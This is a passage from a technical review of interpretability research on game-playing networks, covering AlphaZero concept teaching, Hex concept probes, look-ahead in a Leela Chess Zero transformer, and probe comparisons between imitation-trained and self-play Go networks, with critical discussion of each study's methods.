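Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, took part in the teaching experiment. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They attempted four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then attempted four new ones. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

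| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The 2025 version prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the percentages in both versions fit 7 of 16. Together the players improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52.

One concept combined small tactical provocations with long-term plans. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster solved none of this concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones after it.

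Players have long known how to provoke a pawn weakness, and Schut and colleagues suggest that any novelty may lie in the combination of such familiar ideas. They concede that it isn't always obvious to a person what a concept's puzzles have in common. Teaching the concepts also failed in some cases. One concept favours space and active pieces over regaining material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles for this concept but rejected its move in a later one.

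The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, and Schut and colleagues call it statistically significant. The standard error seems too small. Scores change in whole puzzles, so with this pattern of gains and losses, a standard error calculated in the usual way across concepts would be at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, compared with about seven using the reported figure.

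Schut and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and mention other possible reasons for the improvement. Puzzles were randomly assigned to come before or after the lesson, so some players may have received easier ones afterward. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have encouraged the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues consider this less likely for elite players, who search for such moves routinely. All four grandmasters received the same kind of lesson, so the experiment can't show whether they improved by learning a particular concept or by getting used to AlphaZero's style. A comparison group that studied equally difficult AlphaZero positions, chosen without the concept vectors, would help distinguish the two.

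## AlphaZero in the game of Hex

Most of the chess evidence on self-play shows what a probe can decode from the agent, but not whether the agent can use it. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested both in Hex, a board game with much simpler rules than chess. They probed an AlphaZero-style agent for nine concepts known to human players. For seven of these, they also built positions that the agent could win only by using the concept.

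In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to build an unbroken chain of stones from the top edge to the bottom, and White tries to build one from left to right. Stones never move or leave the board. A game can't end in a draw, because a player can fully block the opponent only by completing their own chain.

Placing each stone next to the last is slow, so players learn patterns that connect stones across a gap. The simplest is the *bridge*. Seymour's strategy guide *Hex* gives an example with white stones on c6 and e5. The stones don't touch, but the empty cells d5 and d6 each touch both of them. If Black plays in one of these cells, White connects the stones by playing in the other. Hex players call such a pattern, including its empty cells, a *template*.

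The nine concepts are all templates of this kind:

| Concept | Meaning | Form probed |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | Stones that the opponent can't separate | Long-term and short-term |
| Edge | A stone that the opponent can't cut off from an edge | Short-term |
| Bottleneck | The attacker can threaten to reach an edge move after move, but the defender's blocks build a winning chain | Short-term |
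| Escape | The attacker already has a stone further along the edge, so the threats succeed | Short-term |
| Dead cell | An empty cell that can't affect the result, whoever fills it | Long-term |
| Captured cell | An empty cell that one player can make dead if the opponent plays there | Long-term |

A concept is *short-term* if using it is enough to win the game, usually because the template is already linked to the player's edges, and *long-term* otherwise.

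*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained the agents to measure how playing strength depends on computing power. The main agent's network has eight fully connected layers of 512 neurons. Unlike a convolutional network, it has no built-in information about which cells are neighbours. The agent builds a search tree of 64 nodes for each move. Black moves first and wins with perfect play. As Black, the agent won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on a 9×9 board.

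### Scrambling the cells

Lovering and colleagues generated their Hex positions, whereas McGrath and colleagues took their chess positions from human games. For each concept, Lovering and colleagues made about 2,500 boards, using roughly 2,000 to train the probes and 500 to test them. Boards with the concept contained its template at some location, plus random enemy stones. Boards without it were similar but had the template's stones on random cells. Generated boards avoid some of the accidental associations in real games, such as a concept appearing mostly late in the game. But these boards may never occur in the agent's own play, so the probe scores might not hold for ordinary positions.

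The researchers trained a linear probe for each concept on the input and on every layer. For the control, they moved the contents of every cell $i$ to a randomly chosen cell $\sigma(i)$, using the same rearrangement throughout, and kept the original labels. They then trained a second set of probes on the network's activations for the scrambled boards:

$$H_s[\sigma(i)] = H[i]$$

Here $H$ is a board and $H_s$ is its scrambled version. Selectivity at each layer is the gap in accuracy between the two sets of probes.

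Suppose the rearrangement sends c6 to a1, e5 to h8, d5 to b7 and d6 to g2. The bridge in Seymour's example then always appears as white stones on a1 and h8 with b7 and g2 empty. The scrambled board contains the same information, since anyone who knew the rearrangement could reverse it, but stones on a1 and h8 form no connection in Hex.

This control should give a selectivity of about zero on the raw input, because a linear probe can do equally well on both sets of boards by moving each weight to the cell's new location. Positive selectivity at a later layer therefore means that the network makes the concept easier to decode when the stones are arranged as Hex requires. Part of the difference may arise simply because scrambled boards are unlike anything the network saw in training.

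Selectivity was high for short-term concepts and slightly lower for long-term ones. Probes were less accurate for dead and captured cells than for the other concepts. Selectivity was low for the bottleneck and the escape because probes could easily detect these concepts even on scrambled boards, which left little room for improvement. Lovering and colleagues suggest that they are easy to detect because both occur along the edges and so have fewer possible arrangements. Their low selectivity is therefore not evidence that the network fails to encode them.

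### Middle layers and last layers

By the end of training, probes for long-term concepts were most accurate in the middle layers, and probes for short-term concepts were most accurate in the last layers. Lovering and colleagues found the same pattern in agents with two and four layers. They offer two explanations, which could both be true. Recognising a short-term concept may require more layers because the network must trace connections across the whole board. Short-term concepts are also directly relevant to the next move, which the network computes from its last layer.

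A probe could separate boards with a template from boards without one by detecting that one player is winning, without detecting a bridge. On a short-term board, the player with the template is about to win. Scrambling doesn't rule out this explanation, because moving the template's stones to random cells would usually remove the win along with the template. The last layers should encode who is winning clearly, because the value head uses their output.

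The comparison also mixes different concepts, because the published plot combines all the probes but only the bridge, crescent, trapezoid and span appear in both forms. Comparing the best layer for each of these four concepts in its two forms would better test whether context alone changes where the network encodes a concept.

Other researchers have looked for Hex concepts without probes. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents attention maps for 19×19 Hex, which show how strongly a network weights different cells. One map highlights a *virtual connection*, a set of cells through which a player can join two groups even if the opponent moves first. The map covers only one position, so it doesn't show how reliably the network picks out such connections.

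### Testing whether the agent can use a concept

For the behavioural tests, Lovering and colleagues built 100 positions per concept. In a bridge test, the agent's stones form a chain between its two edges, with a bridge as the only gap. The opponent's stones form a chain between the opponent's edges, with a gap at the same place. The opponent plays into one of the bridge's two empty cells, and the agent must play the other. If it plays anywhere else, the opponent can complete its chain and win.

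Probes and behavioural tests measure different things. The agent may not use a concept that a probe can decode. It can also pass a behavioural test for bridges without representing them internally, because its search may try the right cell and reach a position that is a win under the rules.

The tests had to use positions in which the agent couldn't delay the tested move and still win, because AlphaZero's training loss depends on who wins, not on how soon. In one position from self-play, Black had a guaranteed win through three bridges, and most available moves had estimated values above 0.98. When Lovering and colleagues continued the game 100 times from there, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of them. Its pass rates were also lower on versions of the tests in which the opponent had no immediate threat, since it could ignore the bridge for a while and still win.

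By the end of training, the agent could use all seven positive concepts to win. For dead and captured cells, the researchers let the agent play on against itself and checked whether it ever filled the useless cell. The final agent still failed about 25% of these tests. This may be mainly because a wasted move doesn't change the result once the game is decided, rather than because the agent can't recognize useless cells. The lower probe scores for these concepts are some evidence that the network also encodes them less clearly.

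All the positive tests involve a connection that is about to be completed. An agent with a general ability to stop an opponent's winning chain might therefore pass them without distinguishing a trapezoid from a crescent. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that pass rates differed between concepts, though they also describe the rates as similar.

### Search improves before the policy network

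Lovering and colleagues repeated the probes and tests on 21 saved versions of the agent. They ran the behavioural tests both on the full agent, which chooses moves with MCTS, and on the policy head alone. Pass rates began to improve about 50% of the way through training, and the full agent improved before the policy head. For the bridge, the agent became able to find the right move at about 60%.

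These percentages appear to be based on the number of saved versions rather than the amount of compute. Jones saved the agents at exponentially growing amounts of compute, so the halfway version had used far less than half of the total. For example, if each version used twice as much compute as the one before, the tenth of 20 would have used about 0.1% of the total.

Results on the behavioural tests also began to improve before results on the probes. Lovering and colleagues counted improvement as starting at the first version with a 5% gain over the baseline. Both sets of results levelled off near the end of training. The researchers conclude that MCTS finds the concepts first and that the network learns them as it is trained to match the search.

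The comparison between search and the policy head is the stronger evidence for this account, because both were tested on the same positions and scored in the same way. A 5% gain means something different for a probe than for a behavioural test, because random moves would rarely pass the test, while a probe that guesses between two equally common answers is right half the time. Which measure starts to improve first could therefore depend on the threshold for improvement.

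The claim that "MCTS discovers concepts" also needs some qualification, because the search procedure itself doesn't learn. It used 64 nodes throughout, so any improvement from one saved version to the next had to come from the network's policy and value estimates. The network must therefore have contained information useful to the search before the probes showed a clear gain. Lovering and colleagues call this early information "pre-conceptual". As further evidence, the share of positions in which the search scored the correct move at least one standard deviation above the average began rising before the pass rates did.

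The researchers tested whether this early information was the layout of the board. Each cell has its own set of weights in the network's first layer, and they compared these sets by their dot products. By the 15th of 20 saved versions of the network, the cells with the weights most similar to a given cell's nearly matched its true neighbours. The network thus had to learn which cells are adjacent, much as Othello-GPT had to learn the relations between squares from arbitrary tokens. But the similarity between neighbours' weights started to increase only after the first gains on the behavioural tests. The agent apparently didn't learn the layout before the concepts, although later layers could have encoded adjacency in a way this comparison would miss.

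The study also doesn't establish whether the agent's moves depend on the representations that the probes found. The researchers didn't check whether the agent misplays the boards on which a probe fails to detect a concept, and they didn't edit the activations. Similar timing could arise because the network uses the encoded concept, or because the encoding and the agent's play both developed from some other improvement.

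### Where a self-play concept comes from

The search first finds a winning move in one position, not the general idea of a bridge. Anthony and colleagues say that in their own Hex system, the search plans case by case and the network then generalises from those plans. A bridge can appear at many places on the board, and a network that encodes the shared pattern can predict the search's choice in all of them.

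Suppose Black plays d5 in Seymour's example, 50 cells are still empty, and an untrained policy gives each of them a probability of 2%. If the search finds that d6 wins and puts 90% of its visits there, the gradient of the policy loss with respect to the network's score for d6 is

$$p - \pi = 0.02 - 0.90 = -0.88$$

so training raises that score sharply. After many such positions, the policy head favours the reply before any search. The value head is a second possible source of concepts: the network could in principle begin to encode bridges because their owners tend to win, before the search makes good use of them.

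Nothing like this happens when a model is trained on fixed transcripts. In games played at random, d6 would follow d5 in about 2% of cases, so a prediction of 2% would already be correct and the average gradient would be zero. In expert games, d6 would follow much more often, so the model could learn the bridge, but only because the experts already knew the reply. The model could also learn what a search engine had discovered from games the engine played. In each case, the model can't use what it has learned to find a better move than the recorded one.

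## Look-ahead inside the Leela Chess Zero network

The policy head of a self-play agent learns to predict the result of a search over future moves, and the network could do this well by working through some of those moves internally, which is called *look-ahead*. McGrath and colleagues' probe for a threat of checkmate was compatible with look-ahead, but also with recognising common mating patterns. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) used interventions to look for it in a network from Leela Chess Zero, the open project that follows AlphaZero's method. The paper studied single passes through the network, without the engine's tree search. Such networks play well even without search; a Lichess bot that used only the policy head of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600.

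### One token for each square

Some Leela networks are convolutional, like AlphaZero's, but this one is a transformer. It has 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and, by Jenner and colleagues' count, 109 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares has its own token, and every square can attend to every other. The input gives the piece on each square, so the network doesn't have to reconstruct the board as Othello-GPT does. The policy head scores each move using only the final vectors for two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on, called the *target square*. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

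The original network also receives the seven previous positions. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to work without them, so that they could alter a board without inventing a history to match. The fine-tuned version was as strong as the original.

This network's training falls between imitation and self-play. According to Jenner and colleagues, it was trained with supervised learning on searches that an earlier Leela model had produced. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), who studied the same network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, report that it has the same training targets as AlphaZero, which are the search's visit counts and the result of the game. However, as AlphaZero's network improves, it strengthens the search that produces its next targets, while this network learned from another network's searches. Any look-ahead inside it therefore developed as it learned to predict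 recorded search results, although self-play was needed to produce those results.

### Puzzles that a small network can't solve

A network can choose many good moves without looking ahead, so Jenner and colleagues searched for positions where it probably could not. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of play. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the solver makes moves 1 and 3 and the opponent makes move 2.

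They discarded every puzzle in which a small convolutional Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves. They kept only puzzles in which the large network gave each of those moves at least 50%, and in which the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained. (Two later studies that reuse this procedure give the small network's thresholds as 5% and 70%.)

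In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where Black has to capture it with a pawn. White then gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Without the rook move, the knight move just loses a piece, so looking ahead to h4 would help a network choose g6.

Sacrifices like this are common in the selected puzzles. The first two moves have the same target square in 83% of these puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection.

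### Patching the square of a future move

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a "corrupted" board by adding or removing one pawn or by moving one other piece. They looked for changes that cut the large network's probability for the solution to below 10% but hardly affected the small network's output. Such a change should affect a calculation of future moves but not a simple rule of thumb. They then patched activations from the corrupted board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the drop in the *log odds* of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

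In the knight puzzle, the corrupted board differs at h6, on the file where the rook will land. Patching h6 has the largest effect in an early layer, because the two runs don't yet differ much elsewhere. In the middle layers, the largest effect comes from patching h4, the target of the rook's future move. In the late layers, it comes from patching g6, where the policy head reads the knight move.

The averages over all the puzzles follow the same sequence. At layer 10, patching the target square of move 3 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. Patching the opponent's target square had no comparable effect when it differed from the solver's. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this may be because the opponent's reply is obvious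 in these puzzles.

This result shows that the network's final choice of move depends on something stored at h4. It doesn't yet show that the network stores the move "rook to h4" there, since the same vector could hold facts about the current position, such as which lines through h4 are open.

### Cutting one connection

Information at h4 has to reach g6 to affect the choice of the knight move, and only attention heads can carry it there. Each head adds to square $i$ a weighted sum over all squares,

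$$\sum_{j=1}^{64} A_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $v_j$ is what the head reads from square $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the weight it gives that square. Setting $A_{ij}$ to zero for $i$ = g6 and $j$ = h4 stops one head from carrying anything from h4 to g6 and leaves the rest of the network intact.

When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the target of move 3 to the target of move 1. This is one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, yet setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 18% or lower. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, however, removing the single weight lowered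 the log odds by less than 1.5, and the network presumably has other routes for the same information.

Other heads seem to help compute the consequences of a future move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. For the piece that makes move 3, they blocked the matching heads from reading the square where it would land, except for the connection back to its starting square. In the example, rook heads could then no longer carry information from h4 to the squares a rook there would attack. They tested this on puzzles whose solutions continue past move 3, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of them. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

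The evidence for head 12 applies mainly to sacrifices. In the 17% of puzzles where moves 1 and 2 have different target squares, most effects were weaker, and cutting the single connection had less effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may do a different job in these puzzles.

### A probe for the move after next

The attention result also gave Jenner and colleagues the design for a probe. It scores every square $y$ as a possible target for move 3 by comparing its activations $h_y$ with those at the target of move 1, $h_{t_1}$:

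$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V h_{t_1} + c\big)$$

Training adjusts $U$, $V$ and $c$. This kind of probe is *bilinear*, meaning it is linear in either square's activations when the other's stay fixed. A second probe of the same form finds the square the piece moves from. The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest.

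The probe's accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights. The abstract gives 92% as the accuracy for the whole move, but the results plot labels it as the accuracy for the target square.

Comparison with an untrained network shows that training made the future move much easier to decode, but not that the trained network had chosen the move. By layer 12, a trained network has computed many facts about the current position, perhaps including which squares would allow a check. A probe trained on about 16,000 puzzles might combine these facts into a prediction that the network never makes. The interventions make this less likely because they show that the network's choice depends on information passing between the same two squares.

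### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the solver's later moves. He reused Jenner and colleagues' puzzles for moves 3 and 5 and collected about 2,200 more, with looser criteria, for move 7. He grouped the puzzles by which moves share a target square, and the results differed greatly between groups. The table shows the effect of patching the target square of the solver's next move after an exchange of moves.

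| Solver's move, opponent's reply, solver's next move | Effect |
|---|---|
| The reply lands on the square the solver just moved to, and the next move goes elsewhere | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | Moderate |
| The next move lands on the square of the reply | Weak |

This order held for moves 3 and 5, and less clearly for move 7. Cruz takes this to suggest that the network processes moves at different distances in similar ways. Head 12 in layer 12 fits this interpretation because it also carries information from the target of move 5 to that of move 1 in some groups. This head matters most when the line ends in checkmate, and another head in the same layer matters more in other lines. Some groups, including three-move puzzles with three different target squares, did not depend strongly on any single head.

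Cruz states in the abstract that the network can look up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence for move 7 is weak. Patching its target square had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz also places move 7 near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The count includes the move being chosen and the opponent's replies, so a line of seven moves contains four by the solver.

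Jenner and colleagues studied only one line in each position, which leaves open whether the network compares several. Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions in which the network assigned at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and high probability to one continuation of each. Only 609 met all his conditions. When he patched the target square of move 3 in one line, the probability of the other line's first move often rose.

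One would expect this if the network used the later moves of each line to judge its first move. The network needn't compare the lines directly. Because the probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, anything that makes one line look worse raises the probabilities of the alternatives. Cruz found little sign that head 12 carries information between the two lines. He also concedes that he can't tell from his results whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

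### Solutions that disappear before the output

All of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles were ones the network solved. Sandmann and colleagues studied failures, using a method called the *logit lens* to find out which move the network would choose if it stopped early. They set the contributions of all layers after a given one to zero and applied the policy head to what remained. Most of the playing strength comes from the last few layers. In a tournament between these shortened networks, the version that stopped after layer 10 had an Elo rating of 1082, the version that stopped after layer 13 had 1670, and the full network had 2268. (The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.)

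The network's preferred move can change several times before the final output. In one puzzle that the network solves, Black gives up a knight on g3 with check, White captures it with a pawn, and Black's rook mates on h6. The table shows the probability, in percent, of three possible first moves.

| Black's first move | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
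| Knight to g3 (correct) | 26.7 | 19.0 | 39.1 | 28.0 | 49.2 | 87.6 |
| Rook to h6 | 2.6 | 9.4 | 28.3 | 51.7 | 9.6 | 0.2 |
| Queen to g1, check | 22.7 | 49.0 | 22.4 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

Sandmann and colleagues describe the rook move that ranks first at layer 12 as a positional idea, but it is also move 3 of the solution. If the network stores a future move on its target square, the policy head may misread it as a move to play now. This explanation is a guess based on one puzzle, but one could test it on the whole collection.

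In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first at some middle layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using criteria like Jenner and colleagues', they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. In the forgotten set, 87.3% of solutions involve a sacrifice and 45.6% end in checkmate. In 68.3% of cases, the network chose a quiet move instead. Forgotten puzzles also appeared in four other Leela networks.

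Middle layers often favour checks and captures, so they could rank a correct move first for shallow reasons. To check for this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave a similar pattern with somewhat smaller effects. Cutting the single connection in head 12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

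In their most useful test, they cut this connection to see whether the early solution depended on it. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had indicated look-ahead and the correct move still led just before the last layer. Cutting the connection removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. Cutting a similar connection in a second head as well raised the share to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds, because the information can travel by other paths. Even so, the count of 8,648 probably includes many puzzles in which the correct move led for a while without any look-ahead.

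The value head's estimates are another reason to be cautious about the claim that the network had solved these puzzles internally. It assigned an average win probability of 21.6% to the forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% to the solved ones. After the correct move was played, its estimate for the forgotten puzzles rose to 75.6%.

### A preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the lost solutions to *priors*, general preferences that serve the network well in most games. To measure such preferences, they used Stockfish's scores for concepts such as king safety and threats. If $s$ is the position, $s_m$ the position after move $m$, $c$ a concept's score and $\pi_\ell(m)$ the probability of the move at layer $\ell$, then

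$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

is the average change in the concept that the layer's preferred moves would bring about. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats, and late layers gave more weight to protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the failures, they added a fixed vector to the activations of every square after layer 13, chosen to weaken the preference for reducing the opponent's threats. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4% among those not used to choose the settings. With one fixed setting, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that were not used to choose it. Random vectors of the same size helped much less.

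The vector clearly counteracts whatever suppresses these moves. But puzzles usually reward aggression, so a push towards aggressive play would improve the score even if the network had never found the solution. With the vector, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the chosen concepts merely stand for checks, captures and sacrifices, and found that three of the four safety concepts worked better than this would predict. This supports a bias towards safety as a cause, but it doesn't show that the network had already worked out every recovered puzzle.

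Sandmann and colleagues ruled out the training targets as the source of the network's preference for safe moves. They took the search that generates Leela's training data and ran it on the forgotten puzzles, where it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution, but they were probably too rare in the training games to correct a preference that is usually right. The last layer is also useful, because without it the network would miss 23.3% of the puzzles it now solves.

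In normal play, the tree search corrects most of these errors. The engine found the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it could examine eight positions and in 97.8% when it could examine 800.

### Squares as addresses

These experiments give stronger evidence than the concept probes on AlphaZero because they change the network's activations and measure the effect on its choice of move. They also concern future moves, which the input doesn't contain.

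The layout of Leela's network makes look-ahead much easier to find. Each square has its own token, so a researcher who knows the solution to a puzzle also knows which tokens to intervene on. In AlphaZero's convolutional network, each step passes information only between neighbouring squares, so there is no single connection from h4 to g6 to cut. In transformers trained on transcripts, the tokens are past moves or characters. The square of a future move has no token, and researchers would first have to find a direction in the activations that represents it. Differences in how easily researchers can find look-ahead may therefore reflect the architecture more than the training.

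Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues did not test any network trained to predict human moves. Karvonen intervened on such networks' representations of the current board and estimates of player skill, but not on representations of future moves. Training on human games could also encourage look-ahead, since strong players calculate ahead and a sacrifice is hard to predict without working out what follows it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that a transformer another group trained on Stockfish's evaluations might also look ahead, because its design and strength resemble Leela's, but they did not examine it. A direct comparison would involve training Leela's architecture on human games and cutting the same kind of connection on puzzles that the new network solves.

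## Two Go networks read with the same probes, one imitation-trained and one trained by self-play

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022), Tomlin, He and Klein ran the same probes on an imitation-trained Go network and on ELF OpenGo, an open-source self-play agent similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Both networks receive the board as input, so the probes test whether the networks represent Go concepts, rather than whether they reconstruct the board.

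In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The empty points next to a group of stones are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and a group with one liberty left is in *atari*. In a *ko*, the players could capture and recapture single stones forever, so the rules forbid an immediate recapture.

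### Labels from teachers' comments

Tomlin and colleagues took their board positions from the Go Teaching Ladder, an archive of lower-rated players' games that volunteers reviewed move by move. They used 9,524 games with 458,182 comments, whose median length was 14 words.

They labelled the positions in two ways. For *keywords*, they recorded which of 30 common Go terms appeared in the comment on a position. They did the same for 60 control words, half of them the most frequent words in the comments and half of them about as common as the Go terms. For *patterns*, they wrote rules that detect four formations on the board itself:

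- A *wall* is a row or column of at least four adjacent stones of one colour.
- An *eye* is a group of empty points that stones of one colour completely surround.
- A *cut* is a move that stops the opponent from connecting two groups on the next turn.
- A *ladder* is a chase in which a group repeatedly escapes from atari, only for the opponent to threaten it again. The rule marks moves that would start or continue one.

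The keyword labels are noisy. Reviewers mention things that never happened in the game, and they often leave out an obvious eye or atari because both they and the player can see it.

For every label, the researchers trained a linear probe on the raw board, which they call layer 0, and on each layer of each network. They repeated this ten times, each time testing on a different tenth of the data, and reported the average for the best layer.

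Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because always answering "absent" would be right about 97% of the time even for a term that appears in 15,000 comments. Tomlin and colleagues instead used the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (ROC AUC). The curve plots the share of true cases a probe catches against its share of false alarms, as the threshold for answering "present" varies. The area under it equals

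$$\text{AUC} = \Pr\big[s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big[s(x^{+}) = s(x^{-})\big]$$

where $s$ is the probe's score, $x^{+}$ is a random position with the label and $x^{-}$ a random position without it. Suppose two positions with the label score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The labelled position has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, however rare the label is.

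### Similar scores in both networks

The table gives the averages and some of the individual terms.

| Label | Imitation-trained | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four patterns | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Average of the 30 Go terms | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| *Pincer* (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| *Joseki* (a standard sequence of moves) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| *Fuseki* (the opening) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
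| *Ko* | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| *Reading* (calculating a sequence) | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| *Atari* | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| *Eye* | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| *Overplay* (an overly aggressive move) | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| *Up* (towards the centre) | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Go terms were significantly more predictable than control words, and the two networks' scores correlated at 0.97. ELF OpenGo scored higher on 24 of the 30 terms and lower on only two, but no gap exceeded 0.06.

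In both networks, the probes decoded patterns best from early layers and keywords best from later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the comments describe more abstract features than simple rules can capture. Ladders were the hardest pattern to decode from both networks, and were harder to decode from the imitation-trained network than from ELF OpenGo. The imitation-trained network also often misplayed ladders, though the researchers describe this observation as anecdotal.

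### How much the correlation shows

The correlation is weak evidence that the training method matters little, because some words are easier than others to predict from any representation of the board. *Pincer*, *joseki* and *fuseki*, which had the highest scores in the imitation-trained network, are mainly opening terms. A probe could do well on them just by detecting that the board is nearly empty. One control word, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, and in ELF OpenGo only *pincer* scored higher. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that such words tend to accompany particular Go concepts.

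A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each word's score is the sum of a part $b$, which is the same in both networks, and a part $g$, which depends on what the particular network has learned. If the two networks' $g$ parts are unrelated to each other and to $b$, and vary equally, the correlation between the scores is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_g^2}$$

where $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_g$ are the standard deviations of the two parts across words. In each network, the published scores for the 30 terms have a standard deviation of about 0.09. A correlation of 0.97 then allows $\sigma_g$ to be about 0.015. The two networks could therefore have learned entirely unrelated things about the 30 terms and still produce this correlation, provided that what they learned changed the scores by only a few hundredths. The real differences are of that order, since ELF OpenGo's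 average lead is 0.022.

Noise in the comments also makes the scores more similar. If a reviewer mentions *sente* (the initiative) in some positions but not in similar ones, no network can predict the word perfectly. Two networks that come close to this limit will have similar scores even if one of them encodes the concept more clearly. The pattern scores are so close to 1 that they also leave little room for a difference.

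Subtracting what a probe can achieve without the trained network would make the scores easier to compare. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) similarly compares its Othello-GPT board probes with predictions from simple summaries of the moves, such as who last played on a square and how long ago. For Go terms, the summary might include the number of stones and the location of the latest move. Tomlin and colleagues probed the raw board, but they calculated the 0.97 from total scores rather than from each network's gain over its own input.

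The Go terms were also significantly easier to predict from the imitation-trained network than from a copy with random weights (p = 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶), but the study doesn't report the size of the difference. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives an untrained-network baseline for ELF OpenGo, so the study doesn't establish how much self-play training added to ELF OpenGo's scores.

### Other differences between the two networks

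Training is only one of the ways in which the two networks differ.

| | Imitation-trained | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 228,000 recorded games | Games against itself |
| Targets | Recorded moves | Search results and winners |
| Architecture | An earlier convolutional design for predicting Go moves | Similar to AlphaGo Zero |
| Input | 7 planes: stones by colour and number of liberties, and ko | 17 planes, including some earlier positions |
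| Strength | About 1900 Elo on a public server | Above 5000 Elo in self-play, an inflated figure |

These differences make it hard to attribute any gap in the scores to training, but they also make it more notable that the two networks scored nearly the same. Unless the differences happened to cancel out, none of them had a large effect on the scores for these labels. The main weakness of this argument is that the labels may not be sensitive enough to reveal an effect.

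*Ko* shows how hard it is to explain a gap between the two networks' scores. The imitation-trained network has an input plane for ko but sees only the current position. ELF OpenGo also sees earlier positions, so it can detect that the players have been capturing back and forth even when no recapture is currently forbidden. This extra input could explain its higher score even if the training method had no effect.

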